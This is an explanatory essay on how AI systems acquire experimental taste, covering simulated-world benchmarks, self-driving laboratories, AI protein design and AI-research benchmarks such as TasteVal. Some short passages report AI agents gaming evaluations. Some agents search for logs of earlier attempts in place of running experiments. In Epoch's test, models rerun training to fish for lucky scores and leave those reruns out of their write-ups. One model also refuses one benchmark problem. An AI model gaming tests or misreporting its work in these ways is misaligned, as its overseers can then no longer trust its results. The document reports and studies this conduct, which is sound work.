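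Gundlach and colleagues had to rely on this kind of extrapolation because their largest model had 29 million parameters. Their estimate also depends on how well they tuned the LSTMs, and it leaves a 6.5-fold gain unexplained. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 figure, looked in published results for gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible. Controlled experiments are better evidence on this point than a statistical fit to models that differ in many ways, so small tests probably understated the transformer's advantage, though by how much is uncertain.

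*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another possible reason for it. Companies may have found methods that work well at large scale because they were building ever larger models and looking for such methods. If so, researchers with little computing power might find different methods, and small tests would be a better guide to those.

### Practising in simulated worlds

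Simulations need only software, without the real data and equipment that small tests still require. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* cites the cost of laboratory work as its reason for testing models on 137 small simulated biological systems.

*An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) reports how ARIA's AI scientist, Albert, performed in five virtual worlds. Each world has about five hidden rules, which Albert has up to 24 hours to work out using three to six virtual instruments. In the chemistry world, Albert found all five rules when running on GPT-5.5 but only two when running on Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a world about causes and effects, it found every rule with Gemini 3.5 Flash and missed one with GPT-5.5. With either model, it found at most three rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds.

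Scores had risen sharply over about six months of model releases, and both companies have since released newer models. But the scoring is generous, because it uses the best of three attempts and doesn't penalise false rules. A model that found three rules and invented two more would score the same as one that reported only the three. Some agents also looked for logs of earlier attempts instead of running experiments, until Rowstron and Chadha blocked access to those logs.

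In a second test, Albert mixed 40 compounds to make the best possible material and paid for each experiment. In some versions, it could save notes about good strategies, but not answers, and read them in later attempts. This is close to learning taste through practice, but the notes helped surprisingly little. Letting Albert write its own programs didn't help much either.

When experiments cost money, judging a researcher requires considering how many experiments they needed as well as their final result. Pareto, the company behind another benchmark, points out in *Introducing LEAPBench* that a laboratory can spend much less if it finds the same answer in 7 attempts rather than 27. In *LEAPBench*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 30 attempts at each of 55 optimisation tasks. Scoring the models on how quickly they improved, rather than on their final result, changed the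 winner on 25 of the tasks.

Knowledge that a language model learned from text can replace some tests. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) compares Claude Opus 5 with specialised methods on 23 molecule-design tasks. The model achieved 66% of one method's score with 21% as many evaluations, and 64% of another's with 2.1% as many. In the method described in *LABO* (2026), a language model predicts results across the whole range of options, and the system runs a real test only where it rates the predictions as unreliable. This method beat the others in the comparison on six tasks, but it works only if the system correctly identifies the unreliable predictions.

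### Noticing that the simulator is wrong

Albert's simulator is accurate by definition, but scientists can't assume that theirs are. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested whether AI agents notice when a simulator is wrong.

An agent has to measure three properties of a heated plate, including how well it conducts heat. It gets the results of one experiment, can design four more, and can fit a simulator to the data. For each property, it must give a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. In some tasks the simulator leaves out some of the plate's physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate or a change in conductivity as the plate warms. The "real" plate is a more detailed simulation, so Weston and colleagues know the right answers exactly.

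The table shows how often the agents' ranges contained the true value when the simulator left out physics. A well-calibrated agent would score about 95%.

| Model | Default reasoning effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 21% |

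A good fit and accurate predictions did not guarantee that the inferred properties or laws were correct. In one task the simulator matched the data almost perfectly but gave a conductivity that was 12% too low. Even when Opus and the other Claude 5.5 models estimated the properties incorrectly, the result of a further experiment fell within their stated range every time. The model trained on simulated planetary systems likewise made good predictions using a wrong law.

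GPT-6 Astra did well mostly because it designed experiments that avoided the simulator's faults. For example, it heated the plate gently, so that the plate's conductivity hardly changed. In one task the true conductivity was 0.70. Astra gave a range of 0.68 to 0.72, but Opus used only strong heating and gave 0.80 to 1.75. Identifying the physics missing from the simulator was less important. Astra's ranges contained the true value 82% of the time even when it failed to identify the missing physics, compared with only 77% for Opus when it succeeded.

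Advice helped only a little. Telling the Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges changed nothing. Describing Astra's strategy to them brought their estimates closer to the truth, but it also narrowed their ranges, which missed the true value almost as often as before. Longer reasoning helped much more, with the same limit on experiments, although Opus had to write at least 14 times as much as Astra to match it. This counts somewhat against Sourbut's suspicion that extra thinking soon stops helping without new results. But the older and open-weight models gained almost nothing, so the extra reasoning seems to have relied on something the newer models had already learned.

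A flawed simulator can still give the right recommendation, and because every simulator is imperfect, researchers can't reject them all. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to choose among four designs for the software that runs language models for many users. For each problem, a simulator with a deliberate flaw recommended one design. The problems came in pairs that had the same flaw and recommendation but different workloads, and the recommendation was right for only one of the two. A model that always trusted the simulator would therefore solve exactly one problem in each pair.

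GPT-6 Astra solved both problems in 79 of 87 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 65, but every other model did so in fewer than half. In about a quarter of the answers that correctly identified the flaw, the model still chose the wrong design, sometimes by rejecting a good recommendation. Hwang and colleagues explain that a simulator can be wrong about every design and still rank them correctly, because an error that affects all the designs equally cancels out in a comparison.

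### When practice on a stand-in transfers

A system that trains on a stand-in's scores learns to predict those scores, including the part that has nothing to do with the truth. If *B* is that part, which is peculiar to the stand-in, the score is

$$S = rV + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,B$$

Picking the highest score favours candidates with a high *B* as well as a high *V*. With a validity of 0.5 and 1,000 candidates, the winner is on average 1.62 standard deviations above the mean in *V* but 2.81 above it in *B*. A system that studied such winners would learn more about the stand-in's quirks than about good ideas. *V* contributes more than *B* to the winner's score only when the validity is above about 0.71. If *B* comes from a systematic error, repeating the test doesn't help, because the error is the same every time.

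Using several stand-ins helps if their errors are different. Two with a validity of 0.5 and unrelated errors have a combined validity of 0.63, and four reach 0.76. Adding more doesn't help if they all share the same errors. Scannell and Bosley found that a second test can even reduce the share of successes if it mostly duplicates the first and poorly predicts results in patients. Practicing in many different simulated worlds should help in a similar way. A system could learn habits that are useful in all of them, such as changing one thing at a time and repeating surprising measurements, even though each world's rules are false outside it.

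Researchers still need full experiments to find out how valid a stand-in is and where it fails. These experiments should include some candidates that the stand-in rejected and cover the conditions in which researchers will use it. Weapons designers checked their stand-ins against records of past explosions. An AI company could do the same with records of its large training runs, without any new runs, but those records would be a poor guide to a method unlike any the company has tried at full scale.

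This kind of practice develops only experimental taste, because someone else has already chosen the goal, such as a higher benchmark score or the conductivity of a plate.

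## How much do self-driving laboratories lower the cost of experiments?

Researchers can also get more evidence for their money by making real experiments cheaper. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment and robots carry it out, so work doesn't have to pause while a person decides what to try next. If these laboratories made experiments cheap enough, an AI system could learn research taste directly from real results and would need fewer substitutes for real experiments.

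### How the loop works

Suppose a chemist wants the highest possible yield from a reaction.

1. The chemist sets the goal and lists what the laboratory may vary, such as temperature, time and the amount of catalyst, with limits for each.
2. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict the yield of every untried recipe, with a margin of error. The margin is narrow near recipes the laboratory has tried and wide far from them.
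3. A selection rule uses these predictions to pick the next recipe.
4. Robots mix the ingredients, heat them and measure the yield.
5. The model updates its predictions with the new result, and the loop returns to step 2 until the chemist is satisfied or the money runs out.

This method is known as Bayesian optimisation. A common selection rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best result so far, counting any result that falls short as zero. If the model's prediction for a recipe is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the best yield so far is *y*\*, then

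$$\text{EI}=\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,Y-y^*)]=(\mu-y^*)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu-y^*}{\sigma}$$

where *Y* is the yield the experiment will give, and *φ* and *Φ* are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. Suppose the best yield so far is 70%.

| Recipe | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 70% | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
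| A | 72% | 2 points | 84% | 2.2 points |
| B | 68% | 10 points | 42% | 3.1 points |
| C | 70% | 0.5 points | 50% | 0.2 points |

The rule picks B because its yield could turn out much higher than the current best, even though its predicted yield is lower. If B yields only 61%, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes and the laboratory probably tries A next.

Expected improvement is a special case of the value-of-information formula, for a chemist who will use only tested recipes and whose measurements have no error. The chemist can also account for cost. If B cost twice as much to run as A, its expected improvement per dollar would be lower, and A would be the better choice. But the rule only ranks recipes on the list the chemist wrote in step 1. The chemist can't use it to find a different catalyst or to tell whether anyone needs the product.

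### How many experiments the loop saves

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed attempts to measure the benefit of these labs. The main measure is the acceleration factor, the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the lab's algorithm needs. The reference is usually random search. Across 33 comparisons, the factor ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

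They also report that the factor tends to rise with the number of variables, which makes sense because random search wastes more attempts when there are more combinations to try. Grouping their 33 comparisons by number of variables shows that the trend is loose.

| Variables | Comparisons | Median acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 |
| 5–7 | 9 | 5 |
| 8–10 | 4 | 11.5 |

These figures need some caution. Only seven of the comparisons used new physical experiments for both methods, and most of the others replayed old data. The speedup also depends on the target result. One laboratory that designed tough plastic structures reached one target 18 times as fast as a grid search and another 56 times as fast. Only about 40% of the 111 studies that Adesiji and colleagues examined measured performance, and laboratories with disappointing results may have been less likely to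 do so.

The algorithm's lead over random search, measured by the best result found so far, peaks after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrinks. A laboratory that can run nearly all the possible experiments gains little from choosing well among them.

Comparisons with people are rarer. In one, 50 expert chemists and an optimiser tried to improve the yield of the same ten-variable reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser was ahead on average by the fifteenth. The optimiser found the best recipe within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found it. The chemists presumably started well because they knew something about such reactions, while the optimiser started with no such knowledge. A language model trained on the chemical literature might provide the same head start.

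An acceleration factor counts experiments but not the time and labour each one takes. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) proposes measuring the total running time per sample and the number of commands the robots complete without human help.

### The A-Lab

The best-known self-driving laboratory is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which makes inorganic powders. Its researchers chose 58 compounds that should be stable according to calculations and that they believed nobody had made. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. The team reported in a 2023 *Nature* paper that the laboratory had made 41 of the 58 compounds in 17 days, after trying 355 recipes.

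Models trained on published syntheses proposed the recipes for 35 of the 41 compounds, and the laboratory found recipes for the other six by learning from its own failures.

A group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop then re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their main objection was that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the laboratory had probably made a known disordered compound, in which different metals are mixed at random. The calculations had predicted compounds in which the same metals occupy separate, regular positions. The two kinds of compound can have very similar X-ray patterns, and the software's analysis was too crude to distinguish them. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous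 laboratory could do.

The robots made the powders, but critics dispute what the powders were. The critics have the stronger case, because a claim to have made an ordered compound needs evidence that the compound is ordered. A system trained on these results would have been rewarded for dozens of claimed discoveries that probably weren't real, and running more experiments with the same analysis would have repeated the error.

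### A laboratory directed by a language model

In 2025 OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, a project described in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* by Smith, Wong and colleagues. The laboratory made a fluorescent protein using the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells, and people set the goal of lowering its cost. GPT-5 designed plates holding dozens of different reaction mixtures, and software checked that the robots could make them. GPT-5 then used the measurements to plan the next round.

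The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and its yield per litre was 27% higher. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. Before GPT-5 saw the paper that set the previous record, it suggested several of the cheap ingredients that turned out to be important in that paper, which is some evidence of experimental taste.

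GPT-5's share of the saving is harder to determine. Bacterial extract and DNA had accounted for more than 90% of the previous record's cost. Ginkgo's standard protocol used a fixed amount of each in every reaction, less than the earlier team had used. The published costs imply that this reduction alone produced roughly 40 to 50% of the saving per gram, although it would have saved nothing if GPT-5's mixtures had not kept the yield high.

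After the second round of learning from results, people also improved the extract and changed the DNA design. They then gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Performance jumped in the next round, but nobody can tell which change caused the improvement because they all came together. Smith and colleagues also didn't run a second campaign with a standard optimiser, so the project has no acceleration factor.

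The team did test one kind of judgment. In the early rounds, another language model acted as a senior scientist and scored the proposed designs, and the laboratory ran the ones it preferred. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low scores, and costs kept falling after the team stopped scoring. The scores may therefore have been poor predictors of which designs would work best, although the team could not settle the question.

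The laboratory's small plates were an imperfect stand-in for the 2-millilitre tubes in which the record was set, because reactions in the tubes get more oxygen. Of the six best mixtures, the one that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in the plates. Smith and colleagues found this by retesting a varied selection of promising mixtures in tubes, partly by hand. The result was also somewhat specific to the fluorescent protein. When they used one of the best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, only six were produced in amounts large enough to see in a standard test.

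### Protein designs in November 2026

Better predictions can save more experiments than robots do. Biologists often want a small protein that sticks to a particular target, such as a molecule on a cancer cell. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) notes that early projects had to screen 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find such proteins, while recent methods need only tens or hundreds. Most of that reduction came from specialised models that predict protein structures, which let researchers discard bad designs before making them.

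On November 24, 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, including at least one for each target.

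The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported a success rate of 19%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because success rates depend heavily on the target. In a second experiment, GPT-6 models redesigned existing proteins instead of inventing new ones. Of the redesigned proteins, 128 of 182 nanobodies (small antibodies) and 179 of 272 fragments of medical antibodies bound.

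Three months earlier, Shanehsazzadeh had tested a different division of labour, in which Claude operated the specialised models itself. People chose 16 targets and wrote a 16,000-word guide to running a design project. Claude then chose where on each target the designs should bind, ran the software and ranked 30 designs, with no human input on design decisions. Two outside laboratories tested the designs. On the 15 targets that gave usable measurements, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound.

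One target had recently been used in an open competition, where 9 of 245 designs bound. Of Claude's 90 designs for the same target, 28 bound. At those rates, a laboratory would have to make about 27 of the competition's designs to get one binder, but only about three of Claude's.

Designing for one target took 24 hours and had a computing budget of $10,000, or about $330 per design. Designing for 14 targets at once took 48 hours and $50,000, or about $120 per design. Claude replaced days of expert work, but these figures exclude the cost of making and testing the proteins. Claude received no binding results while it was designing, so these projects lacked the feedback that defines a self-driving laboratory. They show how much an AI system can do before the first test, using models that other scientists had trained on data from decades of experiments.

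### What automation does not make cheaper

Automation cuts the cost of labour, idle machines overnight and badly chosen experiments, but it does much less to reduce the cost of materials or the time spent waiting. Smith and colleagues report that reagents and disposable equipment, rather than staff, make up most of the cost of experiments in an autonomous laboratory. People still prepared and loaded the supplies, and the team had to drop most of the enzymes GPT-5 suggested because nobody sold them.

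OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes repeated rounds of experiment as the bottleneck in much of life science, and autonomous laboratories are built to remove that bottleneck. But most of Ginkgo's reactions had to run for 20 hours before the robots could measure them. Experiments on living cells can take longer. Adam, a robot that Ross King and colleagues described in 2009, could start more than a thousand yeast experiments a day, but each took up to five days. King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has since been building a successor, Genesis, designed to run a thousand tiny yeast cultures in parallel. Running that many cultures at once produces much more data, but it doesn't make the yeast grow faster.

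Some materials also have to age before researchers can tell how good they are. In 2020 Peter Attia and colleagues searched 224 fast-charging methods for the one that would make a battery last longest. Testing every method until the batteries wore out would have taken more than 500 days. They finished in 16 days by predicting each battery's lifetime from its early cycles and letting an algorithm choose which methods to test. They could trust the predictions only because they had already worn out many other batteries.

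In medicine, the expensive tests come after the automated ones. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes how Google's Co-Scientist system proposed possible drugs for an aggressive blood cancer. One compound worked well against one line of laboratory-grown cancer cells and less well against two others. Thakur points out that such results cannot replace the animal and human studies needed to show that a treatment is safe and effective.

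An example with invented but plausible prices shows how these costs combine. Suppose a conventional search takes 120 experiments, each needing $60 of labour and $40 of materials, for a total of $12,000. A self-driving laboratory with the median acceleration of 6 needs 20 experiments. If labour falls to $5 per experiment, the 20 experiments cost $900, less than a tenth as much. Adding $100 per experiment for the robots and instruments brings the total to $2,900, about a quarter of the original cost. If the best material then needs a $100,000 ageing test, the project costs $102,900 instead of $112,000, a saving of 8%.

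The robots' share of the cost also depends on how much the laboratory uses them. Running half as many experiments on the same equipment doubles the equipment cost per experiment, so these systems suit problems that need many similar tests.

### What a system could learn from such a laboratory

The 29,527 mixtures tested at Ginkgo are about 17 times the 1,700 small experiments estimated earlier for a scientist's whole career. Smith and colleagues think this is enough data for reinforcement learning, which would let a model keep what it learned instead of rereading the results for each project. The data would also include the failures that published papers leave out. Shanehsazzadeh has released the measurements for all 1,320 designs, nearly three-quarters of which did not bind. A model could learn from these measurements what an unpromising design looks like.

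The data are useful for learning experimental taste only if the measurements are reliable. Repeated reactions at Ginkgo initially varied by more than 40%, but staff reduced the typical variation to 17% by reformulating several ingredients. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, noise sharply increased the number of experiments needed when small changes in a recipe had large effects. To catch a systematic error like the A-Lab's, someone has to check a sample of the results by an independent method, as Shanehsazzadeh did by sending most designs to two laboratories.

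Thousands of results from one project may also be less useful for learning than they seem. They all concern the same reaction, and GPT-5 had only five chances to revise its plans after seeing a round of results. A system would probably learn more broadly useful habits from a hundred varied projects of 300 experiments each than from one project of 30,000, though changing projects requires new equipment and supplies and more human work. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Ada Fang, Kevin Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where software can check proposed solutions at almost no cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so the system has to learn from sparse and delayed feedback.

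These laboratories provide very little data on problem selection. People chose the A-Lab's compounds, the protein made at Ginkgo and the targets for Claude's binders. No matter how many mixtures the Ginkgo project tested, it involved only one choice of problem, and its measurements could not show whether cheaper fluorescent protein was the best use of six months of robot time.

AI systems are starting to help choose what to study, however. GPT-5 suggested ingredients that were not on its list, and the team bought those it could find, so the model helped set the range of the search as well as choose experiments within it. Thakur also describes Robin, a system that analyses the results of one experiment and suggests the next question. While studying a disease that damages central vision, it recommended measuring which genes a promising compound switched on, and the result pointed to a gene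 involved in moving fats out of cells. Robin was choosing a small problem within a larger one that people had given it, and results of that kind could arrive within weeks. A laboratory could start a dataset on choosing problems by recording which of these follow-up questions led to useful findings, but the dataset would cover only questions small enough for the laboratory's own instruments to answer.

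## How well does AI design experiments for a given problem?

In most laboratories, results depend on the equipment and staff as well as on who chose the experiments. The choice of experiments is easier to isolate in AI research, because a person and a model can work on the same problem with identical computers. TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) made this comparison on 8 research problems, with 24 human experts and 20 models released between 2023 and 2026.

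### How TasteVal works

Each attempt at a problem involves a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher, either a person or the model being tested, decides which experiments to run and describes them in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 (a graphics processor widely used in AI) and reports the results without interpreting them. This division of work keeps a Researcher from gaining an advantage by programming well. The Coder is not told whether the Researcher is a person. A second language model rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and a third checks the Coder's reports for advice.

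The Researcher has 40 hours of processor time, must finish within 120 hours, and can run only one experiment at a time. Thinking doesn't count toward the 40 hours. The problems include choosing training data, training small language models, and making models resist prompts designed to misuse them. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the problems from scratch and keep them secret, so that no model can have seen the answers. The Researcher sees each submission's score on one set of data, but the final result comes from a second, hidden set.

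The experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and had done research related to their problem. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the topic first, and none was allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline, while each model's result is an average over six attempts. The baseline is therefore harder to beat than a typical expert's attempt.

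The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much processor time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. Two attempts rarely finish level, so the comparison uses the lower of their two final scores. If *s* is that score and *C*(*s*) is the processor time at which an attempt first reached it, then

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

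If an expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours and a model reaches 1 after 20 hours, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2, even if it goes on to finish at 1.5. If the model finishes below the expert, its multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the model's final score, divided by the model's full 40 hours. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, has a multiplier of 0.07, so the expert needed about three hours to get as far as o1 got in 40. For models far from the expert's level, Jaffe and Sherburn first measure against an older or newer model and then convert the result.

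A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. It doesn't mean a laboratory would need only half as many processors, because a longer run lets the researcher learn from more rounds of results, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

### Two measures of progress

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because there are only eight problems and a model's multipliers on them often differ by orders of magnitude. The overall multiplier is a geometric mean, so a model that was ten times as efficient as the expert on four problems and half as efficient on the other four would get about 2.2. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one problem, but dropping that problem for all models barely changes its result.

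The trend is more certain than any single model's figure. Until December 2025, the multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0. When Jaffe and Sherburn varied their method, for example by leaving out the newest models or changing how they converted between references, the median estimate of the recent doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months.

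They also measured how good the final result was, regardless of how quickly the Researcher reached it. On this scale, a deliberately weak submission scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
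| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The difference probably arises because scores flatten out as a run goes on. Suppose that near the end of a run, each doubling of processor time adds 0.1 to the score. A model that is always 0.1 ahead of the expert will finish at 1.1 and reach the expert's final score of 1.0 in 20 hours instead of 40, for a compute multiplier of 2. A model that is 0.2 ahead will finish at 1.2 and have a multiplier of 4. Each additional 0.1 in the final score therefore doubles the multiplier.

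The table fits this explanation. Between o1 and GPT-5.2, the final score rose by 0.48 and the multiplier quadrupled. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the final score rose by 0.44, but the multiplier rose eightfold. Jaffe and Sherburn also recalculated everything as if the runs had stopped early, when scores were still climbing steeply. With this smaller budget, the compute multiplier doubled more slowly and the final score doubled faster, which is what flattening would produce.

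The acceleration since December 2025 may therefore mean that models reached the level where a small improvement in judgment saves a lot of computing, rather than that their judgment began improving several times as fast. The saving is real for a laboratory that knows what score it wants, but a laboratory that wants the best result from a fixed budget has gained much less. Forecasters prefer to measure progress by this saving because they can put it straight into takeoff models.

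### What the models did with their budgets

To see whether the models had new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and label 540 of the models' official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. A submission was "tuned" if it followed an existing recipe, "composed" if it combined published parts in a new way, "modified" if it changed the structure of at least one part, and "invented" if at least one part did not exist in the literature. None of the 540 was "invented", and neither were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, including the experiments that failed.

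The experts didn't invent any new methods either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. A week with one processor may not be enough for anyone to invent a method. Because neither the models nor the experts did, TasteVal cannot show how well a model would do on a problem that needs a new idea. Combining known parts well was enough to beat the expert, and attempts with higher multipliers contained more composed and modified submissions.

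The AI company Prime Intellect found much the same when it had AI models try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. No model produced a fundamentally new method, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the others. The models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results.

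The best human experts still handled noise better than AI models in TasteVal. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied when they changed nothing, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also packed several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea partway through, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt, and the experts proposed about 49.

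Measuring noise first helps a Researcher tell real improvements from chance. If repeating the same experiment gives scores with a standard deviation of 0.01, two runs of identical methods will differ by more than 0.01 nearly half the time. A Researcher who keeps every change that appears to help will soon be building on changes that did nothing. The models' lead despite this habit suggests either that they chose better changes or that the habit does little harm on TasteVal, whose problems Jaffe and Sherburn designed to have low noise.

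Opus 5.0's multiplier rose with reasoning effort, from 0.58 at low to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest setting. Jaffe and Sherburn then required the model to keep working while an experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. This version searched the literature more widely, wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results, and listed in advance what would make it cancel an experiment. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at the highest setting, though the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no gain. The total cost rose by 53%.

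That is a useful trade when processors are scarce. But the extra thinking took place between experiments and could draw on new results, so it doesn't show how far a model could get by thinking alone.

### Predicting a result before running the experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn used their 1,173 scored experiments, which came from four of the problems, to test how well models can predict an experiment's score. The models saw the problem, a description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments and scores from the same attempt.

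The error is the size of the miss divided by how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next in that attempt. If scores had typically changed by 0.10 and the prediction was off by 0.04, the error is 0.4. Predicting the latest score again gives an average error of 0.61, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.56. Even a perfect forecaster would average at least 0.21, because training and scoring vary at random. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this limit by rerunning 24 of the experiments nine times each.

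The best models' average error is about halfway between 0.61 and 0.21. Average error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and if the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. Better forecasting of exact scores probably explains little of the recent gain, because prediction has improved slowly while the compute multiplier has risen sharply.

A model can also choose well without predicting scores accurately, since it only has to rank the options. Foster and colleagues' automated researcher captured 42% of the possible gain just by reading the candidate programs. The test is also harder than it looks, because it contains only experiments that a Researcher thought worth running. A Researcher is unlikely to use scarce processor time on an experiment with an obvious result, so the easiest predictions are missing from the data.

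### When there is no score to follow

In most research, nobody supplies an accurate score after each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of the problems to hide how submissions would be scored and removed the data the Researcher could have used to check progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier on these problems fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts also had the score when they set the baseline, so the comparison is unfair to the models.

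Both models responded by putting together their own test data. Opus 5.0, the newer model, often looked for public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a good stand-in for the hidden data is part of experimental taste, and Opus 5.0 did it more sensibly. But the two models lost a similar proportion of their efficiency, so there is no sign yet that newer models handle this problem better overall.

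*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test by the research group Epoch AI. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. Their target was to match the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the method. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, 75 times the TasteVal budget, and no internet access.

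Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. The method also seems to have been copied from earlier work that Sol knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. This is a more serious version of the weakness with noise in TasteVal, because the models understood that the reruns would inflate their scores.

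Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the paper but still did not match its result. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several experiments went badly. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. Their test therefore measures taste and implementation together, while TasteVal separates them.

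The target was also hard to match, because it was a published success. Most researchers who set out to invent a training method presumably don't produce one as good, and no human team attempted the same task on the same budget. The 15% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the models compare with an ordinary researcher.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent without giving it a target score. They took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer fit the model's assumptions. The agent, running on Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use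 and additional processor time to write a paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed the results.

Both of the agents' papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas were good and resembled the ones the original authors had started with. But the agents tested them on small datasets that they had invented or picked by hand, and drew conclusions too early. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. One of the original authors called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

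The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault without help, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. An AI reviewer raised many of the objections the authors later made and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing direction.

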